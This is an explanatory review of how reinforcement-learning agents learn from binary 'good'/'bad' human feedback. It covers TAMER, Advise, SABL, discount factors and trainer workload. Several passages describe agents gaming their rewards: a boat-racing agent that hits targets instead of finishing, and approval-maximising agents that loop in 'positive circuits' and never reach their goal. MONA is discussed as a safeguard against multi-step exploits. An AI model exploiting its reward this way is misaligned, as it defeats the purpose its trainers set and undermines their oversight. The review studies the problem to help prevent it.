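# Deep reinforcement learning from simple binary human feedback: what it can learn and how users experience it

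## What binary feedback is and how an agent learns from it

In deep reinforcement learning from binary human feedback, a person trains a computer program by watching it act and signalling only "good" or "bad". A neural network applies what it learns from each signal to similar situations, so a short session of button presses can shape behaviour well beyond the moments the person saw. The method belongs to interactive reinforcement learning, which *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) reviews for designers of human-computer interfaces. Researchers want to know what a program can learn this way, how much effort and annoyance the teaching involves, and whether the people who teach can foresee what the trained program will do.

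### Agents, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. Suppose a robot has to cross a room to reach a door. The floor is divided into squares, and the robot can move one square north, east, south or west at a time. The program that controls the robot is the *agent*. The *state* is the situation the agent is in, here the square the robot occupies, and each move is an *action*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state, such as "east until the wall, then north". During learning, the policy usually includes some randomness, so the robot sometimes tries a move it would not otherwise make and may find a better route.

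In ordinary reinforcement learning a programmer defines success with a *reward function*, a formula that produces a number after every action. This number is the *environment reward*. Suppose it is 1 when the robot reaches the door and 0 otherwise. The agent tries to maximise the total of its future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1. If the door is five moves away, the reward arrives on the fifth move and is multiplied by γ⁴. When γ is 0.9, that multiplier is 0.66, compared with 0.53 for a seven-move detour, so the agent prefers the short route. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and a robot five squares from the door has no reason to prefer any direction. Researchers call such an agent *myopic*. When γ is 1, the two routes tie, and the programmer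 has to discourage longer routes in some other way. In a small maze much like this room, *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) subtracted 0.01 from the agent's reward for every step.

The *value* of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onward if it keeps to its policy. In the simplest methods, the agent learns these values backwards from the goal. It first learns that the square beside the door is good, then the square next to that one, and it may have to cross the room many times before it has a useful estimate for the far side.

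For a small room, the agent could keep a table with one row per square. A table doesn't work for a robot with a camera, because each image consists of tens of thousands of numbers and hardly any two images are identical. *Deep* reinforcement learning replaces the table with a deep neural network, a function with many adjustable weights arranged in layers, which takes in the raw image and outputs a value or a choice of action. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used a network with 76,035 weights just to condense the screen of a bowling video game.

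Deep networks tend to produce similar outputs for similar images, so what the agent learns in one state also changes what it does in states it has never visited. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi consider this the main benefit of deep networks in interactive learning, because one human signal affects many states. A mistaken signal also affects many states, and the states that a network treats as similar may not be the ones a person would group together.

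### Binary feedback and its alternatives

A *trainer* is a person who watches the robot and, after it moves, presses a "good" button, presses a "bad" button or does nothing. Researchers usually write these signals as +1, −1 and 0. A learning algorithm then adjusts the network's weights so that actions the trainer praised become more likely in that state and similar ones, and actions the trainer criticised become less likely. Many algorithms also store past signals in a *replay buffer* and keep learning from them between presses. Algorithms differ in how they adjust the weights. For example, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which the agent learns to predict the trainer's feedback. Some agents learn from an environment reward as well as from the trainer.

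A trainer's feedback can reduce how far ahead the agent needs to look. Someone who presses "good" whenever the robot takes a sensible step towards the door is already thinking about the whole route, so even a myopic agent, which considers only immediate feedback, can reach the door.

The meaning of "good" varies between studies. In *Multi-trainer Interactive Reinforcement Learning System* (2022), the trainer approves only if the action was the best one available and otherwise disapproves. *FRESH* (2020), another training method, accepts judgments of both actions and states. The two can conflict. If a robot that is meant to reach a door stands beside it and then walks away, the state is good but the action is bad. *FRESH* also gives the trainer "not sure" and "skip" buttons. Without them, silence is ambiguous. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner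 and colleagues, 2024) notes that silence can count as tacit agreement when people choose when to respond. But the trainer may equally have been undecided or not paying attention.

Binary feedback is used here in a narrow sense, to mean approval or disapproval of something the agent did. Other kinds of feedback can also be called binary. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration* (Scholten, Wout and colleagues, 2019) uses "binary corrective feedback", where the two values give the direction in which the agent should change its action. A choice between two video clips is also binary because it has two possible answers.

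*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the main alternatives to binary feedback, which it treats as a special case of rating where the only scores are −1 and 1.

| Feedback | What the person does | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Presses "good" or "bad", or stays silent | A verdict on recent behaviour, without degree or alternative |
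| Numerical rating | Gives a score, such as 1 to 10 | A verdict with a degree |
| Comparison | Watches two clips and picks the better | An order between the two; both may be bad |
| Correction | Improves on something the agent just did | A better version of that behaviour |
| Demonstration | Performs the task | A whole sequence of actions to imitate |

A binary signal carries little information. If the trainer presses "bad" after the robot steps west, the right move could still be any of the other three directions. A demonstration of the five-move route shows the right move for five squares. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) make this kind of difference precise in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They assume that the person's goal is a weighted sum of known features, such as reaching the door and not scratching the floor, and that the agent has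 to find the weights. Each comparison or correction gives one inequality that the weights must satisfy. A demonstration gives one inequality for each action the teacher didn't choose in each state along the way, so five moves with four possible directions give fifteen.

In a small test environment with five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations ruled out the most possible goals. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed the goal further than demonstrations did. An emergency stop, where the person either halts the robot or lets it run, left the most ambiguity about the goal in both cases. Of the four kinds of feedback analyzed, it is the closest to a "bad" button, though the match is loose. The mathematics assumes a teacher who makes no mistakes.

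### Why people use so simple a signal

Many tasks are easier to judge than to perform. Few people could steer every joint of a simulated robot through a backflip, but most can tell a good backflip from a bad one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to backflip by having people choose between clips one or two seconds long. Warnell and colleagues add that a hard task may have no expert to demonstrate it. An agent that only imitates a person will also usually do no better than that person.

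A different problem with scoring by formula is that the formula can reward the wrong behaviour. An obvious formula for the robot gives a point for each move that brings it nearer the door. If moving away loses no points, the robot can step back and forth forever and collect points. If moving away does lose points, the formula penalises the robot for walking around a table in its path. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe a real case of this kind, a boat-racing agent that scored more by hitting targets along the course than by heading for the finish. A person watching would quickly notice such behaviour. In *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) see human involvement as most useful where a reward function is difficult or impossible to define.

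The other common argument for binary feedback is convenience. According to *FRESH*, people find it easier to call an action good or bad than to put a number on it, and Arakawa and colleagues prefer binary feedback because an ordinary observer can give it as well as an expert. *Multi-trainer Interactive Reinforcement Learning System* likewise presents it as a way to reduce the trainer's mental burden. These are plausible reasons for choosing binary feedback, but they are not measurements of effort. The trainer must still decide what counts as "good", and may find it hard to keep that standard consistent as the agent improves.

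### Sparse signals, delay and credit assignment

A trainer who presses a button every two seconds for 15 minutes produces 450 signals. According to Warnell and colleagues, agents that learn Atari games from environment reward alone need tens of millions of video frames. Real trainers are also less regular. Arakawa and colleagues note that people miss actions they would have approved of, that some respond far more often than others, and that a trainer may leave before the agent has finished learning. Human feedback is still often denser than the environment reward, which in the room example stays at 0 until the robot reaches the door.

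The signals also arrive late, because a person needs time to see a move, judge it and press, while the robot keeps moving. If the robot steps towards the door and then turns back, praise for the step may arrive just after the turn. An agent that applies each signal to its latest move then learns to turn back. Warnell and colleagues therefore assume that a signal refers to something the agent did between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. For a robot that completes one move per second, a press at the end of a move would give about 21 per cent of the weight to that move and 26 per cent to each of the three before it. Other designers make the agent pause after every action, which gives the trainer time to respond but slows the session.

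*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which earlier action a piece of feedback was about. It would exist even if people reacted instantly, because a trainer may approve of a single step or of the whole path around the table, and the agent receives the same +1 either way. Spreading the signal over several moves helps only on average, because a bad move that happened to precede a press also gets some credit, which later signals have to cancel. The agent therefore needs more feedback, but a sparse signal provides little.

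### Measuring workload with NASA-TLX

Whether all this pressing and watching is tiring is a separate question from whether the agent learns. The usual instrument is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s, originally for aviation. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, describes workload as what it costs a person to accomplish what the task requires. People rate a task on six scales, during it or afterwards:

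- **Mental demand:** how much thinking, deciding, remembering and looking the task took.
- **Physical demand:** how much bodily activity it took.
- **Temporal demand:** how much time pressure the pace created.
- **Performance:** how successful the person feels, and how satisfied with the result. This scale runs from good to poor, so a high score is a bad one.
- **Effort:** how hard the person had to work to reach that level of performance.
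- **Frustration:** how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed the person felt.

Each scale is a line with 20 intervals, which researchers convert to a score from 0 to 100. In the original procedure, set out in NASA's manual, the person also picks which scale in each of the 15 possible pairs contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times it was picked, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15.

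Suppose a trainer gives ratings of 60, 10, 40, 30, 50 and 80, in the order of the list, and the weights are 4, 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The weighted score is 850 ÷ 15, or about 57, while the plain average is 45. Many researchers use the plain average, known as Raw TLX, because it is simpler. Hart found 29 studies that compared the two versions. Raw TLX was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. Neither score shows that this trainer's main complaint was frustration, so the separate ratings are often more useful than the total.

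Hart also warns that there is no agreed point at which workload becomes too high, and that ratings shift with whatever the person did just before. Scores are therefore most meaningful when compared with others from the same study. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), for example, eight people who rated recorded clips of an agent's behaviour reported a mean workload of 2.05 out of 7. Because they gave numerical ratings and their workload was scored on a different range, this figure cannot stand in for the workload of live binary training. Watching an agent may also be demanding, since Hart cites research in which monitoring tasks that seemed easy produced very high workload through boredom. When the task is teaching, the performance scale is also ambiguous, because trainers might rate either their own teaching or the agent's final behaviour.

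### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical theory can show what an agent would learn from a trainer who behaves as the equations assume, and studies of human teaching show how far real people depart from those assumptions. Simulated trainers, which are programs that stand in for people, let researchers vary silence, delay and error one at a time over many runs, but they do not get bored as people do. Live training experiments use real people, though usually only a few of them and on simple tasks. Questionnaires and body sensors provide evidence about workload, and workshops let trainers describe their experience in their own words. To find out whether trainers can predict what an agent will do, researchers have to ask them for predictions or judgments and compare the answers with the agent's behaviour. Deployed systems show what people do outside the laboratory, generally without a controlled comparison.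 Much of this work used signals richer than binary feedback, or agents without deep networks, so its findings may apply only in part to deep reinforcement learning from binary feedback.

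## Theory: approval treated as a reward to be predicted

### How much information the signals carry

A *bit* is the amount of information needed to answer a question with two equally likely answers, and choosing among N equally likely options takes log₂N bits. At each time step the trainer sends +1, −1 or nothing, which conveys at most log₂3 bits, or about 1.58. A complete policy assigns one action to every state, so specifying one policy takes S × log₂A bits when there are S states and A actions.

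Suppose the robot's room has 30 squares and the robot has four possible moves. A full policy, which specifies a move for every square, takes 30 × 2 = 60 bits. 100 steps of feedback carry up to 158 bits, which is enough in theory, but 158 bits can specify the action in at most 79 states. If the robot has a camera and may see a million different images, a full policy takes two million bits, and 100 steps of feedback provide less than 0.01% of them.

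The real amount is lower still, because a trainer reaches the maximum only by using all three signals equally often. A trainer who is silent on 80 per cent of steps and splits the rest evenly between praise and criticism supplies at most 0.92 bits per step. Each press also applies only to the move the robot tried. If exactly one of the four moves is right in each square and the trainer never errs, a robot that tries moves in random order needs 2.25 presses on average to find the right one. At that rate, 100 presses are enough to find the right move in about 44 squares.

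Most of a deep policy trained on a few hundred presses therefore has to come from elsewhere. Part comes from generalisation across similar images, and part can come from prior training, since a network that already recognises doors only has to learn whether to approach them. Without generalisation, the number of teaching steps needed grows quickly. *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* (2020) analyses an ideal teacher who steers a learner through rewards. The upper bound on teaching steps grows in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions, because the teacher has to lead the learner to each state and teach it there. If the learner explores by picking a random action 10 per cent of the time, teaching it at the end of a 19-move route takes about seven times as many steps, because it often leaves the route before reaching the end.

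The same arithmetic applies to language models, at a much larger scale. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that an episode of reinforcement learning that ends in a single score provides about one bit, even if the model wrote thousands of words. In one experiment that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems supplied roughly 320,000 bits. The company found that training a small add-on of 3 million weights worked as well as retraining all of the model's roughly 8 billion weights. That fits the idea that reward mostly selects among abilities the model already has, though it doesn't prove it. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a speculative essay, recounts a stronger argument, that such training can only bring out behaviour already present in the model.

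These bounds limit how much of a policy the signals can specify, but even a few bits can improve it greatly. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing among N finished training runs adds at most log₂N bits, which is three bits for eight runs, but notes that a single bit can separate a perfect candidate from a poor one. Likewise, if prior training has left the robot equally likely to head for the door or the window, one press may be enough to settle which.

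### The TAMER algorithm

In TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", Knox and Stone assume that the trainer's feedback follows some unknown function H(s, a), the approval that the trainer would give to action a in state s. The agent builds an estimate of this function, written Ĥ(s, a), and repeats a short loop at every time step:

1. Read any feedback h that has arrived since the last step.
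2. If the trainer pressed a button, compute the error, h − Ĥ(s, a).
3. Adjust the weights of the model to make the error smaller.
4. Predict the feedback for every action available in the new state, and take the action with the highest prediction.

This is ordinary supervised learning, which fits a model to labelled examples. Suppose the model predicts 0.2 for east, 0.1 for north and lower values for the other two moves. The robot goes east and the trainer presses "bad", which counts as −1, so the error is −1 − 0.2 = −1.2. If each update corrects a tenth of the error, the prediction for east drops to 0.08, and the robot will go north the next time it reaches that square.

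The example also shows how a TAMER agent explores without built-in randomness. Criticism lowers the predicted reward of the agent's preferred action until another action ranks higher, and the agent then tries that one. Knox and Stone found this sufficient in their own tasks, but they expect it to fail when the trainer doesn't know about a better action or can't tell what it is worth, because the trainer then won't criticise the mediocre one.

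The agent picks the right action as long as Ĥ ranks the actions in the same order as the trainer would, even if its predicted values are inaccurate. This helps when there are too few signals to learn exact values. TAMER skips the update when the trainer is silent, because silence is ambiguous.

When the agent acts several times a second, TAMER divides each press of the feedback button among recent steps, much as Deep TAMER does, according to how likely the trainer was to be responding to each step. Knox and Stone tested this on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough momentum to climb one. Each step lasted about 150 milliseconds, and they assumed a delay of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, so the agent divided each press among three or four steps. The agent averages its descriptions of these steps, counting each in proportion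 to its probability, and predicts the feedback for that average. It then compares the prediction with the actual press to correct its weights.

Knox and Stone used a linear model, which predicts approval as a weighted sum of features of the state and action. Deep TAMER uses a deep neural network instead.

### Why a TAMER agent is myopic

TAMER's agent compares predictions of immediate approval and never adds up future approval, so the discount factor γ is 0. Knox and Stone chose this because an attentive trainer has already considered where a move leads. Each press therefore reflects the trainer's judgment of the move and its consequences, which makes it closer to what reinforcement learning calls a *value* than to a reward. If the agent added up these judgments over future steps, it would count the same consequences repeatedly.

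The argument assumes that the trainer can foresee the consequences of the robot's actions. If the robot picks up a key that opens a door ten minutes later, the trainer has to know that the key matters. Knox and Stone list hidden behaviour and delayed results as cases that might require a different method.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes the drawbacks of myopic learning. It leaves credit assignment to the trainer, limits the agent's chances of finding an ingenious solution, and makes the trainer responsible for avoiding long-term harm. However, a myopic agent may be less prone to exploiting flaws in its reward when the exploit takes several steps. *MONA* (2025) develops this advantage into a training method for AI safety. The agent receives its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improved future prospects, and it maximises only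 the sum for the current step. It therefore has no incentive to begin a long plan whose early steps the overseer wouldn't approve of. It can still exploit an error in a single step's reward, but *MONA* treats this problem as easier to address.

### Positive circuits

A designer could instead give the trainer's approval as reward to an ordinary far-sighted agent. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) explain why such an agent may avoid its goal.

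Suppose the robot is four steps from the door, the trainer presses "good" (+1) after each step, and the session ends when the robot arrives. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 + 0.97, or about 3.9. The robot could instead step forward for +1, step back while the trainer stays silent, and repeat this forever. That averages +0.5 a step, so the endless loop is worth about 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 50. An agent that correctly maximises approval will therefore never go through the door. Knox and Stone call a repeatable loop with more praise than criticism a *positive circuit*.

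The table compares the two options at different discount factors, with the loop simplified to a steady +0.5 a step.

| Discount factor | Four steps to the door | Circling for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| 0.99 | 3.9 | 50 |
| 1 | 4.0 | Infinite |

In this example, circling becomes the better option once the discount factor passes about 0.84. Extra praise at the door is a poor solution, because at a discount factor of 0.99 the final step would need a reward of about 48 instead of 1, and at a discount factor of 1 no finite reward would be enough.

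The trainer could remove the circuit by criticising every backward step as strongly as they praise a forward one. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) summarises a general rule of this kind for designing reward formulas, called potential-based shaping. The rule assigns each state a fixed score, the "potential", and gives the agent the discounted change in that score as an extra reward. This leaves the best policy unchanged. When the discount factor is 1, this is because the gains and losses around any loop add up to zero. A person pressing two buttons is unlikely to balance praise and criticism this precisely, and trainers tend to praise more than they criticise, which makes positive circuits more likely.

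Positive circuits may also explain why earlier research on human feedback tended to use low discount factors, a pattern Knox and Stone noticed. Designers who write their own reward formulas rarely set the discount factor below 0.9, but those who used human feedback often chose 0.7 or 0.75, and TAMER used 0. One group used 0.99, but its agent took a step every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13 per cent of its full value.

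### Experiments on positive circuits

Knox and Stone began with feedback from 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on Mountain Car. They froze the model of each person's approval and let a conventional learning agent maximise it over 4,000 attempts, at discount factors from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models ended in the worst possible performance, with the car failing to reach the goal in the 400 steps allowed. At 0.99, 18 did. Yet all 19 agents collected more predicted approval at a discount factor of 1 than at 0, even though they failed at the task. One weakness of this test is that the trainers had been teaching a myopic agent, and might have given different feedback if they had seen the car repeating the same movements without reaching the goal.

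A live experiment removed that weakness. Forty-two people recruited online taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each person's robot used one of five discount factors, and training ended when it had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. Trainers pressed one key to send +1 and another to send −1. The feedback wasn't strictly binary, because they could press repeatedly to send a stronger signal.

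Success fell as the discount factor rose. A significantly larger share of agents reached the water all five times with a discount factor of 0 than with 1 (p = 0.0006) or 0.9 (p = 0.03). The difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant, but with only 7 to 10 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Knox and Stone then searched the learned models for loops and found at least one positive circuit in 35 of the 42 (83 per cent). Half of the trainers who criticised more than they praised had still created one.

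Some trainers adapted. At discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most trainers gave more criticism than praise, and the agents that did well were generally the ones whose trainers criticised most. One person who trained an agent at 0.9 reported that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." So people can sometimes get a far-sighted agent to the goal, but they may have to teach in a way that feels backwards.

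People create these loops even when no agent is learning from their feedback. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to judge individual moves by virtual dogs. The goal was to train each dog to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. People answered on a continuous scale, coded from −1 to +1, so their feedback was richer than a binary signal. The researchers added up each person's responses to six moves that formed a loop. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people.

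In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. The dog's moves were scripted so that it seemed to improve, and on the last day it walked the loop. The average total was lower, at +0.67, and 24 of the 37 people gave net praise. Participants praised correct steps less as the dog improved, but most didn't reduce their praise enough to remove the circuit.

In the first experiment, 92 per cent of people thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback at all, so they didn't assume that dogs were myopic. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use praise to communicate that an action was correct, not as a reward that the learner will try to accumulate. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, a later paper by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, also had people teach learning algorithms interactively, including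 some that maximised reward, and found the same strong tendency.

This supports TAMER's treatment of approval as a label on an action. It also helps explain why myopic learning works. When a learner ignores future feedback, maximising approval and following the trainer's judgement of each action lead to the same policy, so the agent doesn't have to know which the trainer intended.

### VI-TAMER and tasks that continue after the goal

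The simplest way to avoid positive circuits is to make the agent myopic. Another way is to allow only negative feedback, so that the agent hurries to finish. Knox and Stone reject this because the agent would hurry towards any ending, including a failure such as falling into a pit.

They propose making the task *continuing*, so that a robot that reaches the door reappears at the start and the approval it receives afterwards still counts. Repeating the four-step route for ever is then worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100, compared with 50 for circling. More generally, suppose a generous trainer adds c to the feedback at every step. In a continuing task, this raises the value of every policy by c ÷ (1 − γ), so their order stays the same. In a task that ends after n steps, it adds c(1 − γⁿ) ÷ (1 − γ), which grows with n and so favours policies that take longer to finish.

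To test the idea, Knox and Stone built VI-TAMER. It learns Ĥ as TAMER does, but chooses actions by *value iteration*, a standard planning method. The agent stores a value V(s) for every state and repeatedly replaces it with a better estimate:

V(s) ← the largest value of Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′) over all actions a

Here s′ is the state that action a leads to. VI-TAMER updated all 30 squares about 40 times during each 0.8-second move, so its plans kept up with the trainer's latest feedback. It needed advance information about where every move would lead, which TAMER does not require. It also updated its model of the trainer at every step, so it in effect counted silence as a score of 0.

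Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment as a continuing task with 107 trainers. Success no longer fell as the discount factor rose from 0 to 0.99, and agents with a discount factor of 0.99 had the highest rate of reaching the water all five times. The differences between groups with discount factors below 1 were not significant, so the experiment gave evidence that far-sighted learning had become workable, but not that it taught the basic route better.

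The advantage of a 0.99 discount factor appeared when the situation changed. Knox and Stone started the agents that had learned the route from ten different squares off that route. At 0.99, 18 of 19 reached the water from all ten. When the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 still got there, compared with only one agent at 0.9, one at 1, and none at lower discount factors. The far-sighted agents seem to have learned something about where the goal was, while myopic ones learned mainly which moves to make. Some agents may also have visited more of the test squares during training, which would have helped them when they started off the route.

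VI-TAMER's success doesn't carry over easily to deep reinforcement learning, because an agent with a camera can't update the value of every image it might see. Most practical algorithms concentrate on states close to the agent's current one, and Knox and Stone found that this brought back part of the problem. In a continuing maze with a discount factor of 0.99, agents that planned only from their current position took a median of 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. This is probably because unvisited states start with a value of 0, while praise raises the value of familiar ones, so the agent keeps returning to places it knows. It then rarely gets near the goal, where the trainer could give it more useful feedback.

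In a version with a pit near the start, where the task ended at the pit or the water, the agents with limited planning surprisingly outperformed VI-TAMER. Knox and Stone suspect that these agents were worse at finding positive circuits, and a weaker optimiser can do less damage when the objective is wrong.

Knox and Stone also reran the 19 frozen Mountain Car models as a continuing task, using an algorithm that updated mainly nearby states. At every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, the car did better than in the version that ended at the goal, but its performance still declined above 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9. They therefore recommend myopic learning for current applications and treat far-sighted learning from approval as a research problem. More than a decade later, *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) still warns that too much praise can trap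 a robot in a loop, and leaves a more robust version of its algorithm to future work.

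## Theory: approval treated as a judgment of the agent's choices

If people praise an action to communicate that it was correct, as Ho and colleagues concluded, an algorithm can learn from the praise without turning it into a reward. Advise, SABL and COACH all do this. Advise treats every press as a label on an action and allows for mistaken labels. SABL also draws conclusions from the trainer's silence. COACH treats a press as a comparison between what the agent just did and what it usually does. The three differ most when a trainer stops praising a good move, which happens often as agents improve.

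### Advise: a label that may be wrong

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, assume that the trainer knows the best action in each state but that some signals come out wrong. A signal is right with probability C, which they call its *consistency*. Suppose the robot has moved east from the same square several times, and let d be the number of "good" presses for that move minus the number of "bad" ones. The probability that east is an optimal move is then:

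P = Cᵈ ÷ (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. Before any feedback, east is as likely to be optimal as not. If C is 0.8, a "good" press has a probability of 0.8 after an optimal move and 0.2 after any other, so each one multiplies the odds that east is optimal by four, and each "bad" press divides them by four. When d is 2, the odds are 16 to 1 and P is about 0.94. With a less reliable trainer (C = 0.6), the same presses raise P to only about 0.69. If C is 0.5, the presses carry no information and P stays at 0.5.

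The formula treats each move separately, so several moves in one square could all be optimal. Griffith and colleagues also assume that the trainer has exactly one best move in mind. Each move then gets a weight of (C ÷ (1 − C))ᵈ. If east has a d of 2 and the other three moves have no feedback, the weights are 16, 1, 1 and 1, and east has a probability of 16 ÷ 19, or 0.84.

Advise is meant for agents that also learn from an environment reward. Such an agent has its own estimate of how likely each move is to be best, and Advise multiplies the two estimates together and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

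| Move | Agent's own estimate | Estimate from feedback | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| North | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| South | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| West | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

Multiplication is the correct way to combine two sources whose errors are independent. It also gives the agent's own experience more influence as the agent learns. If the robot later becomes 97 per cent sure of north from its own experience, the same two presses lower the probability of north to 0.84. In a square where the trainer has never pressed anything, the feedback estimate is the same for every move, so the robot follows its own estimate.

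Because the feedback never enters the agent's calculation of future reward, it cannot create positive circuits. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that counting "right" and "wrong" labels converts them into values. The count is a number, but it measures evidence. A tenth approval raises the agent's confidence that east is right but doesn't change its estimate of how good the outcome will be.

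### Where Advise's assumptions fail

The designer has to supply C. Griffith and colleagues found that when the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made their simulated trainer's feedback almost useless. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in their two small video games, but they warn that overestimating C can produce a poor policy, especially when feedback is rare. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) instead estimates C for each trainer during learning. In its simulations, a trainer who was always wrong was as useful as one who was always right, because the agent could learn to reverse the signals. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still builds on the same formula.

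The formula also wrongly treats repeated presses as independent evidence. With C at 0.8, ten approvals of a move give odds of about a million to one that it is best. But a person who mistakenly believes that east is best will probably approve of it all ten times, so the later presses add little evidence. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues acknowledge this in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015). They set C at 0.7 and tested Advise with 26 people, who judged moves in recorded games of Pac-Man.

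Over 1,000 games of learning, agents that used the human feedback averaged 462 on one board, compared with 444 for agents with a simulated trainer and 426 for agents with no trainer. On a second board the scores were 413, 372 and 354. The simulated trainer did worse than the human feedback because it knew only one way of winning and criticised moves that belonged to other ways. Building a simulated trainer to assume there is one best move can therefore make its feedback worse, and real trainers may be better than such simulations suggest.

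Counting presses also requires the agent to return to exactly the same state, which a robot with a camera almost never does. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replace the count with a deep neural network that estimates the probability y that each action is optimal. The network's training error is −ln(yC + (1 − y)(1 − C)) after a "good" press and −ln(y(1 − C) + (1 − y)C) after a "bad" press, where C is the probability that a press is correct.

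Suppose the network gives east a probability of 0.9 and the trainer presses "bad". The error is 2.30 if C is 1, but only 1.35 if C is 0.8, because the press may well have been a mistake. A single wrong signal therefore changes the network less when C is lower, which matters because the change also affects the network's output for similar images.

Wei and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-jointed robot arm, with a program giving the feedback. When 75 per cent of the signals were correct, the arm collected 14 per cent more reward over training than one using DQN-TAMER, which does not estimate the trainer's reliability. When 60 per cent were correct, the two did not differ significantly, and signals that unreliable carry little information.

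### SABL: what silence reveals

The Advise algorithm learns nothing when the trainer stays silent. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, argue that this wastes information, because people differ in when they stay silent. Many dog trainers reward correct behaviour and ignore mistakes, so a dog that gets no treat has probably made a mistake. If a trainer only ever criticises, silence suggests that the behaviour was correct.

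Their algorithm, Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL), describes a trainer with three numbers. The probability that the trainer misjudges a move is ε. The probability of staying silent is μ₊ after a move that the trainer considers right, and μ₋ after one that the trainer considers wrong. This gives the probability of each response:

| Response | If the move was right | If the move was wrong |
|---|---|---|
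| "Good" | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₊) | ε(1 − μ₊) |
| "Bad" | ε(1 − μ₋) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₋) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ | εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ |

Suppose one of the robot's four moves is right, the robot tries east, and the trainer does nothing. Let ε be 0.05. If the trainer usually praises right moves and ignores wrong ones (μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9), the probability of silence is 0.14 after a right move and 0.86 after a wrong one. The probability that east is right therefore falls from 25 per cent to about 5 per cent. If the trainer usually criticises wrong moves and ignores right ones, the two silence probabilities swap, and the probability that east is right rises to 67 per cent. If the trainer is equally likely to be silent after either kind of move, it stays at 25 per cent.

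A button press means the same thing whatever the trainer's strategy. Both entries in the "good" row contain the factor 1 − μ₊, which cancels, so praise always multiplies the odds that the action was correct by (1 − ε) ÷ ε, or 19. When μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, SABL updates on feedback exactly as Advise does with C = 0.95.

### Inferring the trainer's strategy

In practice the agent doesn't know the trainer's strategy in advance. Inferring-SABL, or I-SABL, infers it from the session so far. If a few squares have had enough presses to make the right move clear, the agent can check how often the trainer was silent after right and wrong moves there, and use those rates to interpret silence on other squares.

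I-SABL does this with a standard statistical method called *expectation maximisation*. It starts with a guess at the policy that the trainer wants, and calculates how well each possible pair of μ₊ and μ₋ would explain the feedback if that guess were correct. It then uses those weights to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the policy stops changing. In each state, the improved policy picks the action with the highest score:

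α × ("good" presses − "bad" presses) + β × silences

Here α depends on how often the trainer makes mistakes, while β depends on the inferred strategy and can be positive or negative. For the trainer who praises right moves and ignores wrong ones, α is 2.94 and β is −1.82, so silence counts against a move about 0.6 times as much as a "bad" press does.

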